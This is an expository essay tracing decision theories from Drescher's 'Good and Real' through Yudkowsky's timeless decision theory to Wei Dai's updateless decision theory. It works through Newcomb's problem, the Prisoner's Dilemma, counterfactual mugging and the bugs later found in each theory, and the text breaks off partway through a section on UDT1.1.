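| Take only the larger box | Take only the larger box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take only the larger box | Empty | $0 |

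Drescher claimed that you should leave the thousand behind even when you are looking at the million, which is harder to accept than that you should *plan* to leave it. He argued that if you took both boxes, the earlier state of the world would have been one that led you to take both, and the predictor would have left the larger box empty. So "if I took both, the million would not be there" is true, even though the million is there and isn't going to disappear. Drescher admitted that this was too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk.

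Once you have seen what is in the box, causal and evidential theorists both hold the contents fixed when they imagine you making the other choice. Drescher instead holds fixed the link between your choice and the prediction, and lets the contents vary. He said one could see the book's theory as "modified evidentialist", and on this problem it differs from ordinary evidential theory.

A perfect predictor makes his position easier to defend, because nobody who sees the million ever takes both boxes. Suppose instead that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way you would respond to seeing the million. If you take both boxes only when the larger one is empty, your policy is worth

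p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

If you always take both, your policy is worth

p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000.

The first policy is better when p is above about 0.50025, almost the same threshold as in the original problem. But this calculation compares the policies before the prediction is made. Some people who see the million could now take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, and Drescher needs his claim about what would have been in the box to argue that they shouldn't.

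Finney's causal argument of 2002, that you might be the simulated person, avoids this claim. Seeing the million doesn't rule that out, since the simulated person sees a million too. Drescher considered the same idea in a footnote to the book but noted a limit to it. Nothing false follows from a true assumption, even an unjustified one. So if the real you assumed that it was real, and could then correctly infer that taking both boxes pays more, taking both would pay more. A defense of one-boxing therefore has to work for someone who assumes that they are not in a simulation.

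### From two prisoners to the golden rule

In Drescher's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore gets a dollar more by defecting, whatever the other does. Drescher stipulated that both players care only about their own winnings, that both will find the correct solution, and that each knows this about the other.

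Drescher's argument for cooperating is close to Hofstadter's, and he used Hofstadter's word "superrationality" for its assumption about the players. If you cooperated as a correct solver of the problem, the other correct solver would cooperate too, and Drescher thought you should cooperate for the sake of that, as you would act for the sake of the million. He added a basis for the argument in an account of choice that also covers the creature with the fruit, the raised hand and Newcomb's problem.

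If r is the chance that the other player makes the same choice as you, cooperating is worth 99r under the evidential formula and defecting is worth r + 100(1 − r). Cooperating is better when r is above 50.5%, compared with about 71% in Hofstadter's game.

Drescher then extended the argument beyond pairs of players. The person you help may not be the one who helps you, and you may already know that you have been helped. Suppose a stranger returned your lost wallet last year, and today you find somebody else's. Keeping it can't undo what the stranger did. But if your decision and the stranger's are alike in the right way, then if you were going to keep this wallet, the stranger would have kept yours. This case is like the transparent box because you act for the sake of something you already have.

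From this, Drescher derived a version of the golden rule and of Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that you should act only on rules you could want everyone to follow. He called the relation between such people *subjunctive reciprocity*. The agent's reasons are still ultimately self-interested, but the agent asks "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" instead of "What's in it for me?" Clark thought Drescher might have given this basic moral rule a wholly naturalistic foundation, though he said he hadn't fully followed the argument on a first reading.

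The argument is weakest in the step from ideal players to ordinary people. Drescher acknowledged in the talk that he knew of no satisfactory account of how closely one person's choice is linked to another's when neither is perfectly rational. If the stranger with your wallet acted out of habit, fear of the police or religious belief, your own reasoning about wallets may reveal very little about what the stranger would have done.

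### The missing definition

In *Good and Real* (2009), a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, the reviewer accepted Drescher's conclusions but not his reasoning. The reviewer understood the subjunctive relation as between a cause and a correlation, and couldn't see why it should matter more than a correlation unless it was a cause. They preferred to say that one-boxing does cause the money to be in the box, because we make a choice before we notice that it has become irrevocable.

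A usable definition of the subjunctive relation has to include the fallible predictor but exclude the smoking lesion. If the relation includes every reliable correlation, Drescher's theory will imply that you shouldn't smoke, as EDT does. But the theory won't cover a predictor who is right 90% of the time if the relation includes only links that the laws of nature guarantee, as with the raised hand.

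Dai quoted the review on LessWrong in 2009 and said he had trouble understanding the relation too. He was also worried that neither evidential nor causal decision theorists seemed to have felt any need to answer Drescher. He considered it a fatal flaw that the chapter on ethics overlooks a difference in incentives between Newcomb's problem and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A predictor gains nothing by filling the box or leaving it empty, but the other prisoner gains by defecting and so has a reason to look for a way to defect while you cooperate.

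Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ and that this might complicate the dilemma. He suggested treating the decision to spend effort looking for a way to defect as a defection, or as a defection with some probability. That works well for two copies of one program, since each should expect the other to start looking too. It is less convincing when one player is a better reasoner and might find a way the other can't.

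Yudkowsky largely agreed with Dai on the main complaint. He considered the subjunctive relation partial progress towards a solution, not something well defined, and guessed that Drescher might agree. The philosophers' silence didn't trouble him at all. After speaking to Drescher at length, he also thought Drescher was trying to get far too much morality out of decision theory, though he still admired the book.

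Drescher agreed about the definition, telling his audience in 2009 that a fully convincing case would require a theory of the relation, which he had not presented, and that Yudkowsky and others might be converging on a more rigorous one. The word "subjunctive" stayed in use longer than his version of the idea, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) has a section titled "Subjunctive Dependence".

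### Metacircular decision theory

Drescher had already begun working on a replacement. On 20 August 2009, a week after Dai posted the first version of updateless decision theory, Drescher proposed what he called *metacircular decision theory* in a comment on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post "Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory". Programmers call an interpreter "metacircular" if it is written in the same language that it interprets.

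Drescher and Yudkowsky largely agreed on the central point. Yudkowsky endorsed the example of the raised hand and explained it in terms of computation. You could know the state of the universe a billion years ago and still not know whether that state had P, because finding out means running a calculation that includes your own decision. He said that you have "logical control" over the result, and that Drescher was the only other person he knew of who had seen this.

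Drescher and Yudkowsky differed over how far to describe the link between the agent's decision and the million in the box as causation. In timeless decision theory, the decision appears in a causal diagram as the *logical* cause of the million. Drescher preferred to say that we "have a choice about" the million, because "control" suggests a cause. He called this a point of terminology, but he also argued for keeping physical causes separate because causal laws, together with the initial conditions, compactly specify everything in space and time. Yudkowsky thought "choose" also had a drawback, because it suggests that several outcomes are really possible. Drescher answered that the alternatives are only hypothetical, which is consistent with determinism.

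In 2010, Drescher devised a counterexample to timeless decision theory, along with a problem in which an agent can simulate its own predictor. According to Dai, Drescher came to regard both his book's approach and the metacircular one as inadequate and started again from a fresh perspective. Dai had the impression that Drescher found updateless decision theory more promising but wasn't sure it was right.

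## What is Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, and how did it come about?

Drescher's theory did not define the link between a choice and the things that accompany it but are not its effects. Yudkowsky drew that link in a causal diagram as an arrow from a computation instead of an act. He announced his theory in January 2008, summarized it in August 2009 and argued for it at length in 2010.

### Announced, shelved and summarized

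In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky retold the story of the two boxes with a being named Omega, a name LessWrong writers later used for any reliable predictor. He said he had developed a formal theory that recommends taking one box without giving absurd advice in other problems, but he didn't state it. When he tried to write it up, he found he was "starting to write a small book", and he put it aside for more important ones. He therefore had some form of the theory at least a year and a half before Dai posted the first version of updateless decision theory.

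In the post, Yudkowsky gave his reasons for wanting a new theory. One came from his field, self-modifying AI. An AI with access to its own source code can easily precommit, so one that starts as a two-boxer will rewrite itself as a one-boxer if it expects to face Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky wanted to know what the AI should turn into if it expected such problems but didn't know their exact form.

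The other reason was his attitude that "rational agents should WIN." He objected to a dialogue in Joyce's book on causal decision theory in which Rachel, who takes the extra thousand, admits to Irene, who leaves it, that she wishes she were more like her. Joyce held that Rachel is consistent, because she wishes for Irene's options and doesn't endorse Irene's choice. Yudkowsky answered that the predictor rewards only the choice, whatever reasoning led to it, so Rachel has nothing else to envy. He thought nobody should claim to be more rational than someone else while envying only that person's choice. Joyce treats Rachel's type as a given, like her height, while Yudkowsky treats it as something she settles by choosing. This is the original dispute again, and Yudkowsky granted that he had no knockdown criticism.

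Yudkowsky published the summary within a week of Dai's August 2009 post. Dai asked why Yudkowsky hadn't said that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, since saying so would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky replied on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of ideas from which a reader with the right background could rebuild the theory. Yudkowsky (2010) then described it in more than a hundred pages in *Timeless Decision Theory*. He presented the theory as an extension of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, and as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. He credited Nozick with asking the right question, which was what separates Newcomb's problem from the cases where dominance seems clearly correct. He also drew on McClennen's work on resolute choice and listed Drescher's book among the other new decision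 theories.

### Causal graphs

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Pearl's standard example is a sidewalk. The season affects how likely rain is and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The probability of any full combination of values is a product with one factor for each node, and each factor depends only on that node's direct causes:

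P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

With Yudkowsky's figures, the chance of a summer day with no rain, the sprinkler on, and a wet and slippery sidewalk is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 4.8%.

The graph also separates seeing from doing. If you see a wet sidewalk, you should think rain more likely, but if you wet it yourself with a bucket, you learn nothing about the rain. Pearl represents the use of the bucket by *surgery* on the graph. He cuts the arrows that lead into the "wet" node, sets the node to "wet", and recomputes. Only things downstream of the node can change. He writes the result as P(y | do(x)). In this notation, the older theories differ in how they weight an outcome O of an act A. EDT uses P(O | A), while CDT uses P(O | do(A)).

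This method assumes the *Markov condition*, which is that the influences left out of the graph affect each node independently. Suppose someone rolls a die, seals copies of the result in two envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. A person in each place then rolls another die and adds the number in the envelope. A graph that shows only the two local dice wrongly represents the two sums as independent. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the envelope holds at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. Adding a node for the number in the envelopes corrects the graph.

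### Two calculators and a missing node

Yudkowsky then replaced the envelopes with two calculators, both about to work out 678 × 987. You inspect them transistor by transistor but don't do the multiplication yourself. A reliable source tells you the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

Once you know the complete initial state of both machines, nothing in an ordinary causal graph still connects them, so their displays are independent in the graph. The graph implies a 25% probability that the Mongolian machine shows 669186 while the one on Neptune shows 669168. A ticket that pays $100 in that event should then be worth $25, but Yudkowsky pointed out that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

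With the dice, a full inspection beforehand removes the correlation, because you can read the number in the envelope. With the calculators, the correlation remains, because you already know every relevant physical fact but haven't worked out a consequence of those facts. *Logical uncertainty* is this uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. An agent that saw every implication of its beliefs would have no logical uncertainty.

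The repair adds a node for the unknown output of the computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. If you read one display, or do the multiplication on paper, you learn the node's value and therefore what the other machine will show. The node also behaves like a hidden common cause in other ways. If three slightly unreliable calculators work out 123 × 456, and two show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086, you would trust the two that agree. The node describes how our ignorance behaves, and Yudkowsky warned against taking the arrows literally, as though a number somewhere outside space were pushing on the displays.

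Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number and so has no probability. Yudkowsky replied by asking them to choose between two gambles. In the first, you die if the product is 669186. In the second, you die unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, which gives you about a 94% chance of dying. Anyone who prefers the first gamble is treating the product as less than 94% likely to be 669186, and is therefore assigning a probability to a fixed number they don't know. Yudkowsky gave no rule for setting such probabilities, and wrote that for the time being one could ask a human mathematician.

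### The decision rule

The second change treats the agent the same way. Pearl's surgery cuts an act off from its causes. This is harmless in a clinical trial where a coin toss assigns patients to groups, because nothing else in the graph shares a cause with the toss. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent's choice shares a cause with the prediction.

Ignoring this can produce bad forecasts as well as debatable advice. Suppose half of all players have taken one box and the predictor has always been right. An agent who starts from this base rate and performs surgery on the act will assign a 50% chance to the second box being full, whichever act it considers. If it takes both boxes, it expects $501,000 on average but gets $1,000. A more careful causal agent includes its earlier state of mind in the graph as a common cause of the act and the prediction. It then correctly expects the second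 box to be empty, and still takes both.

In Yudkowsky's one-sentence version, the rule is: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement." In more detail, the agent does the following:

1. It draws a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, among them the computation that produces its own decision.
2. It conditions on what it knows, including the initial state of that computation.
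3. For each available act A, it sets the output node to A and recomputes everything downstream, which may include copies, simulations and predictions of itself.
4. It takes the act with the highest expected utility.

As a formula, the agent chooses the A that maximizes

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and "□→" means "if the first were so, the second would be". "This computation" is the one that evaluates the formula. It refers to itself by a device from mathematical logic, but it needn't run itself in order to learn its own output, because it only supposes each output in turn. The formula differs from CDT's in where it makes the cut: CDT operates on one physical act, and TDT operates on the output that this act shares with everything else that depends on it.

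### Three cases

For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky imagined Andy, a mind that runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenter copies Andy and his surroundings and has the copy choose. If the copy takes only the second box, the experimenter fills that box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Andy and the copy hear the same recording, which says that the box's contents are already settled. In the graph, one node stands for the output of Andy's computation. Arrows lead from that node to the copy's choice and to Andy's own, and from the copy's choice to the box.

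CDT considers changes to Andy's own choice. That choice has no causal effect on what is in the second box, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. TDT considers changes to the output that Andy and his copy share. If that output is "one box", the copy also takes one box, the experimenter fills the second box, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If it is "both", he gets $1,000. The setup is nearly the one in Finney's 2002 message, but here the argument holds even if Andy is certain that he is the original.

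The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy has the same graph without the box. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because defection dominates: it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A TDT agent sets the output for both players at once, so it compares 5 with 1 and cooperates.

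Cooperating can be the better choice even when you aren't certain that the other player is a copy of you. Let s be the chance that the opponent runs your computation, and suppose that otherwise the opponent's move has no connection with yours. Defecting earns 1 more against an unconnected opponent, whatever that opponent does, while cooperating earns 4 more against a copy. Cooperating is therefore better when 4s is greater than 1 − s, which means when s is above 20%.

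In the paper's version of Solomon's problem, a gene called CGTA makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself offers some protection. The death rates are:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

(Yudkowsky chose gum because smoking really does cause cancer, which might distract readers. His story also includes an earlier study in which 90% of chewers and 10% of others died. Those figures can't be averages of the ones in the table, but the structure of the problem doesn't depend on them.)

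Suppose 90% of chewers and 10% of other people have the gene. EDT's formula gives an 81% chance of death for chewing and a 20% chance for abstaining, so an EDT agent avoids gum. TDT sets the output of the agent's computation to "chew" and changes only what is downstream of that output, which doesn't include the gene. The gene's probability is therefore the same for both acts, and chewing reduces the risk of death whatever that probability is, so a TDT agent chews.

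TDT thus treats the gene differently from the predictor, as Nozick had asked one-boxers to do. The gene influences the decision by shaping the agent's initial state. An agent that knows this state learns nothing more about the gene from its own choice, much as in Eells's tickle defense, where a smoker who has noticed the craving gets no further evidence of the gene from smoking. The predictor's copy resembles the second calculator. Knowing the initial state perfectly doesn't tell Andy what either of them will do, so his choice and the copy's remain linked. Eells concluded that one should take both boxes because he treated the prediction like the gene.

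### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent that uses it would rather have a different one. For example, a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow and can edit its own code today would add an exception to take only one box in that problem, because the edit would cause the predictor to fill the second box.

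EDT has a similar difficulty with Newcomb's Soda. In this puzzle, you drink one of two sodas, assigned at random, and then choose an ice cream. One soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate and earns you $1,000,000 after the study. The other produces an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Eating vanilla earns an extra $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda. After you drink, the expected payoff under EDT is $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla. Before you drink, resolving to eat vanilla gives no evidence about which soda you will get, so an agent who follows EDT would resolve to eat vanilla and later regret it.

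Yudkowsky tried both puzzles on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and those three also chose vanilla, though one first said chocolate. As he admitted, a sample of four proves very little, but the answers are some evidence against assuming that every one-boxer is an evidentialist.

An agent can have reason to want a different decision algorithm even when its own isn't defective. A superintelligence might read your thoughts and threaten to kill your daughter unless you choose whichever of two boxes comes first alphabetically, without considering the consequences. Any sensible agent that could rewrite itself to obey would do so, but that doesn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide. Yudkowsky therefore considered only *decision-determined* problems, in which the payoff may depend on what the agent decides, or would decide, but not on how it reaches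 the decision. Newcomb's problem qualifies if one drops Nozick's stipulation that the being leaves the box empty for people who toss a coin. Yudkowsky then described an agent, Gloria, who makes whichever decision has the best results for the kind of agent that makes it. By construction, no agent can do better than Gloria on these problems, and Yudkowsky designed TDT to agree with her.

A causal theorist can insist on a narrower standard of fairness, under which only acts the agent has actually performed may affect the payoff. CDT is the best possible theory for such problems. Yudkowsky answered with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver must spend $20 on food and gas to rescue you and wants to know whether you will pay him $100 for it. The driver isn't trying to punish any way of thinking, and he would be foolish not to predict whether you will pay. People predict each other all the time,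 if imperfectly, so a theory that works only when nobody predicts anyone leaves out a large part of ordinary life.

Yudkowsky also objected that a CDT agent will sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor fills the box before your choice in 90% of games and after it in the other 10%. A CDT agent that doesn't know which kind of game it is in takes one box, because doing so has a 10% chance of causing the million to appear, and so it gets $1,000,000. If a friend always told it beforehand which kind of game it was in, it would take both boxes 90% of the time and average $100,900. It should therefore pay up to $899,100 to stop the friend from telling it. Yudkowsky called this a terrible sign in a decision theory.

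These arguments show that CDT agents would change themselves, but not that they would adopt TDT. A CDT agent edits itself for the edit's effects, which lie in the future. If it can edit itself at 7 a.m., it will arrange to take one box against any predictor that examines it after 7. It will still take both boxes against a predictor that examined it at 6, because the edit can't change what is in that predictor's box. In the paper, a causal agent named Reena resolves to do whatever Gloria would do on all future problems, but she has no causal reason to include predictions already made. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a better description of what she would become: "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

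Causal theorists can also appeal to Parfit's "rational irrationality", and self-editing doesn't refute that reply. But the reply is little help to someone designing an AI that can edit itself, because the AI won't keep the CDT they install.

### Problems found by 2012

In 2009 Yudkowsky acknowledged that the theory didn't explain how to draw the graph when two computations are only loosely correlated, or when one reasons about the other without simulating it. He added that CDT also takes its counterfactuals as given, so TDT was at least an improvement. That is fair, but TDT relies more on its counterfactuals, because its advice depends entirely on which arrows leave the output node.

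The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether an agent has one definite computation. In "What Program Are You?", a LessWrong post of October 2009, he argued that one can divide any physical object into a program and its data in countless ways. At one extreme, everything runs the same program, the laws of physics, on different data, and at the other, every physical state is its own program with no data. An agent that asks what would happen if every instance of its program chose A therefore gets different answers depending on how it divides itself into program and data.

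Yudkowsky's paper goes a little way towards an answer by distinguishing an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, which is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed. The output node stands for a computation. But two calculators with different circuits will also agree about 678 × 987, so running the same steps can't be the test of whether two systems perform the same computation. We know what the right answer to a multiplication depends on, but we don't know this for two people thinking about whether to return a wallet.

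On 4 February 2010, Drescher gave a counterexample to Yudkowsky's rule for drawing arrows between computations. He had asked Yudkowsky when one computation depends on another, and Yudkowsky had answered that it does when supposing the second's output lets us infer something new about the first's. The counterexample was a version of Newcomb's problem with glass boxes. The predictor puts the million in the large box if exactly one of two statements is true, the first being that you would take only the large box on seeing the million, and the second that a certain very distant digit of pi is zero. You see the million. If you take one box, you can infer that the digit isn't zero, and if you take both, that it is. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on your choice, so someone who badly wanted it to be zero should take both boxes to make it zero, which is absurd.

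Yudkowsky replied that the graph gives the right result if it places the contents of the box downstream of the two facts, and that he hoped to find a principled rule for drawing it that way. Without such a rule, anyone using the theory has to know in advance what does and doesn't follow from a choice, which the theory was meant to determine.

A TDT agent also updates on what it observes, since "the rest of the universe" in the formula includes its observations. Updating needn't change the decision when the observation is downstream of the choice. In Pearl's method, a counterfactual uses the evidence to fix the background conditions and then recomputes everything below the altered node. A hitchhiker who is safely home can therefore still conclude that he would be in the desert if he were not going to pay, and Yudkowsky claimed that a TDT agent would pay. But a coin toss isn't downstream of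 anybody's choice, so a TDT agent that has seen how the coin landed gives no weight to the other result. It therefore refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, Vladimir Nesov's 2009 case in which paying could have brought a reward only if the coin had landed the other way. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to be one that pays, so TDT is reflectively inconsistent by Yudkowsky's own definition. In a 2015 note added to *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he wrote that Dai's theory dominates both CDT and TDT.

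A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* found a case where even a TDT agent should prefer CDT. Omega has two AIs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. You submit a third AI, and Omega shows its code to the other two. Two of the three are then drawn at random to play one Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above, without knowing which opponent they face. If you submit a CDT program, each of Omega's AIs, if drawn, has a 50% chance of facing the other. This is well over the 20% threshold, so it cooperates, for an expected payoff of 2.5 rather than the 1 it would get by defecting. Your program defects and gets 6 when drawn, whereas a TDT program would have gotten 5.

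Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the class of problems he had in mind, because the other players respond to how your program decides and not just to what it does. He also said that the TDT players might adopt a policy of defecting whenever somebody submits a CDT program, which would cut that program's payoff to 1. But carrying out that threat would also cut their own expected payoff from 2.5 to 1, and he acknowledged that he had no account of who gets to commit first in such a contest.

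In "Problematic Problems for TDT" (2012), a LessWrong contributor writing as drnickbone looked for cases in which Omega cares only about choices. In one, Omega announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the second box if that agent took only one box. A TDT agent knows that its choice matches the simulation's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Everyone else can work out that the box is full, take both and get $1,001,000. In another, Omega puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a simulated TDT agent is least likely to pick, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. A TDT agent can do no better than choose at random, which gives it a 10% chance of winning, while everyone else can pick the first box and win.

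The ten-box game works equally well against any theory that Omega chooses to simulate, so it does not count against TDT in particular. The first game is more of a problem for TDT, because simulating a CDT agent instead would not harm CDT to a comparable degree. The second box would be empty, and no agent could get more than $1,000.

Yudkowsky's definition of fairness excludes that game. A TDT agent that took both boxes would get $1,000, while a CDT agent that takes both gets $1,001,000, so the same decision has different payoffs for agents with different algorithms. But if TDT agents were common, a predictor might well have a good model of only TDT and use it to forecast everyone. The few people who reasoned differently would then get the extra $1,000, even though nobody had designed the situation to reward them.

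## What did Wei Dai's updateless decision theory change in 2009 and 2010?

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, devised counterfactual mugging in March 2009. The case exposed a weakness in TDT's use of updated probabilities. Five months later, Dai published a theory that handles it.

### A bet you have already lost

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Omega is honest and predicts reliably, and you will never meet it again. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so you couldn't have signed a contract that would fine you $1,000 for refusing. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands heads in some branches of the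 universe, where other versions of you would collect the money. To rule this out, Nesov stipulated that this coin lands tails in practically all branches.

Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

(0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = $4,950,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, an agent that updates gives tails a probability of 1. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing, so it refuses. Nesov asked whether handing over the money could count as "winning", the standard Yudkowsky had set for rational agents. He later explained that he had designed the case to show where deciding without updating works well, in a way that sounds like the opposite of playing to win.

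CDT and EDT both refuse to pay, but LessWrong's wiki entry on updateless decision theory explains that they would commit to paying at different times. A CDT agent will commit before Omega examines it, because the commitment will cause Omega's prediction. Once Omega has examined it, the agent declines, even if it doesn't yet know how the coin landed. An EDT agent will commit at any time until it learns the result, provided it thinks its decision is good evidence of what Omega predicted.

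An older LessWrong wiki page, *Counterfactual mugging*, describes TDT's answer as undefined. Yudkowsky's comments from August 2009 partly explain why. He wrote that the probability of heads is no longer 0.5 once you have seen the coin, that he still didn't know how to handle this, and that the problem lay outside the class TDT was meant for. But an agent that follows TDT's formula as he wrote it refuses to pay.

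Nesov's case had precursors. Drescher pointed out that section 6.3 of *Good and Real* contains a version of Newcomb's problem with two simulations. He argued there that you should leave the thousand dollars behind even when you can see that the large box is empty. As in Nesov's case, you give up a small sum for a larger one that you would have received if a random event had gone differently. Drescher thought Nesov's version was clearer and more dramatic. A reader of Nesov's post also found that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case in 2007 and attributed it to someone named Korff.

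### The agent as a program inside other programs

Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a bit string, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. It must return its decision as a string, Y. Dai asked how it should choose Y. "Run S" doesn't answer this, because he was asking what S should be.

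Dai then asked what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other string, Z. Any program that calls S with the input X would receive Y and continue accordingly. Dai called these effects the *computational* consequences of the choice. The choice also has *logical* consequences, because fixing what S returns also fixes what certain other programs return. For example, another program, S′, might be written quite differently from S yet always give the same output, or it might always return just the first bit of S's output.

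To apply this to a physical world, Dai treated the universe as a program, or more generally a mathematical object, that contains S. Choosing an output for S then partly determines how the universe runs. Dai had used the same idea in his oracle of 2001 and his five steps of 2006, but he now described it as an algorithm.

An agent can't be sure which program its universe is, so Dai gave it a list of programs it cares about, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each program has an execution history, E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, which records everything that happens as the program runs. The agent's utility function assigns a value to the whole list of histories. If what the agent wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, this reduces to the more familiar combination of a probability for each program and a utility for each history.

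McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, put the rule into a compact notation. On receiving X, the agent gives each possible output Y the value

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest value. The sum runs over every possible list of histories, E. U(E) is the utility of that list, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the agent returned Y on input X.

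M stands for what Dai called the "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates what follows from each output. He assumed the agent had one but didn't explain how to build it. The subroutine has to handle logical uncertainty, which Dai regarded as an open problem. He thought even using expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics might only be a placeholder. A second open problem was how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. When Yudkowsky congratulated him on finding a reflectively consistent algorithm, Dai answered that he hadn't found one yet, because the proposal had "huge gaps".

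In the formula, the agent also never raises the probability of the programs that fit what it has observed. X appears only as the input for which the agent is choosing an output.

### The mugging as a program

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program. He swapped the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for money after heads. The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S answers "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would answer to "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With an accurate prediction, the AI's final balances are these:

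| Output of S for "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Dai's agent therefore pays. The difference between the averages is Nesov's $4,950, but the agent compares them *after* it has received the input "heads". It still gives the balance after tails half the weight, because the program for tails contains a prediction that depends on the answer the agent is about to give.

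Paying can be the better choice even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Let d be the amount by which answering "give $100" raises the probability that Omega predicts that answer. Paying gains d × $10,000 on average when the coin lands tails and loses $100 when it lands heads, so it is better than refusing whenever d is above 0.01. If Omega is equally reliable about payers and refusers, it only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time.

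This result depends on the value of d, which comes from the mathematical intuition, the part of the theory that Dai left open. If the mathematical intuition included no connection between Omega's prediction and S's output, d would be zero and the agent would refuse.

### How Bayesian prediction returns

Dai used an example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came up, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. The input X is the list of colors drawn so far.

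With an empty list, the best answer is 5/10. Suppose the first ball is red. A Bayesian would rule out every order that starts with white and find that red now has a probability of 4/9. Dai's agent keeps all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten balls, each with its original weight. But S receives the input "red" in only half of them. The agent's answer to that input doesn't affect its score in the other half, so those orders add the same amount to every option's score.

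Let p be the answer to the input "red". The part of the average score that depends on p is

½ × [(4/9) × log p + (5/9) × log(1 − p)].

This is highest at p = 4/9, the Bayesian answer. Bayes' rule would divide by the probability of the observation, which would remove the factor of ½ but not change which p is best. The agent makes the Bayesian prediction at every draw and reaches certainty once only one color is left. In Dai's sample run, the last three balls are white and the program gives red a probability of zero each time.

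Updating is therefore a shortcut that gives the right answer when nothing in the ruled-out possibilities depends on what you do now. This condition holds for the urn but not for counterfactual mugging, where Omega's prediction makes the payoff on one side of the coin depend on what you would do on the other.

Dai also mentioned a cruder way to solve the urn problem. The AI could generate random functions from lists of colors to predictions, compute the average score of each, and keep the best. This method compares whole policies, which his general rule did not do. Six months later he had to add that comparison to the theory.

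### Two copies that must choose differently

On 19 February 2010 Dai posted "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)". A comment on the 2024 LessWrong post *UDT1.01* quotes his account of the bug. Dai had assumed that picking the best output for each input would somehow produce the best overall strategy, because the theory already accounts for the links between different instances of the agent. He then found an apparent counterexample.

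Omega makes two copies of you and numbers them 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Both win if they choose differently, and otherwise neither wins.

The two copies run the same code on different inputs. Copy 1 asks what would follow if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, which copy 1 has no obvious way to work out. If it expects copy 2 to reason as it does and pick the same letter, A and B both lose. If it treats copy 2's choice as an independent coin toss, A and B are each worth half a prize. Either way they tie, and a tie-breaking rule such as picking the letter that comes first in the alphabet makes both copies choose A and lose.

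Dai's repair was to choose the policy first. McAllister writes f for a function that assigns an output to every possible input. The new version, UDT1.1, gives each function the value

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

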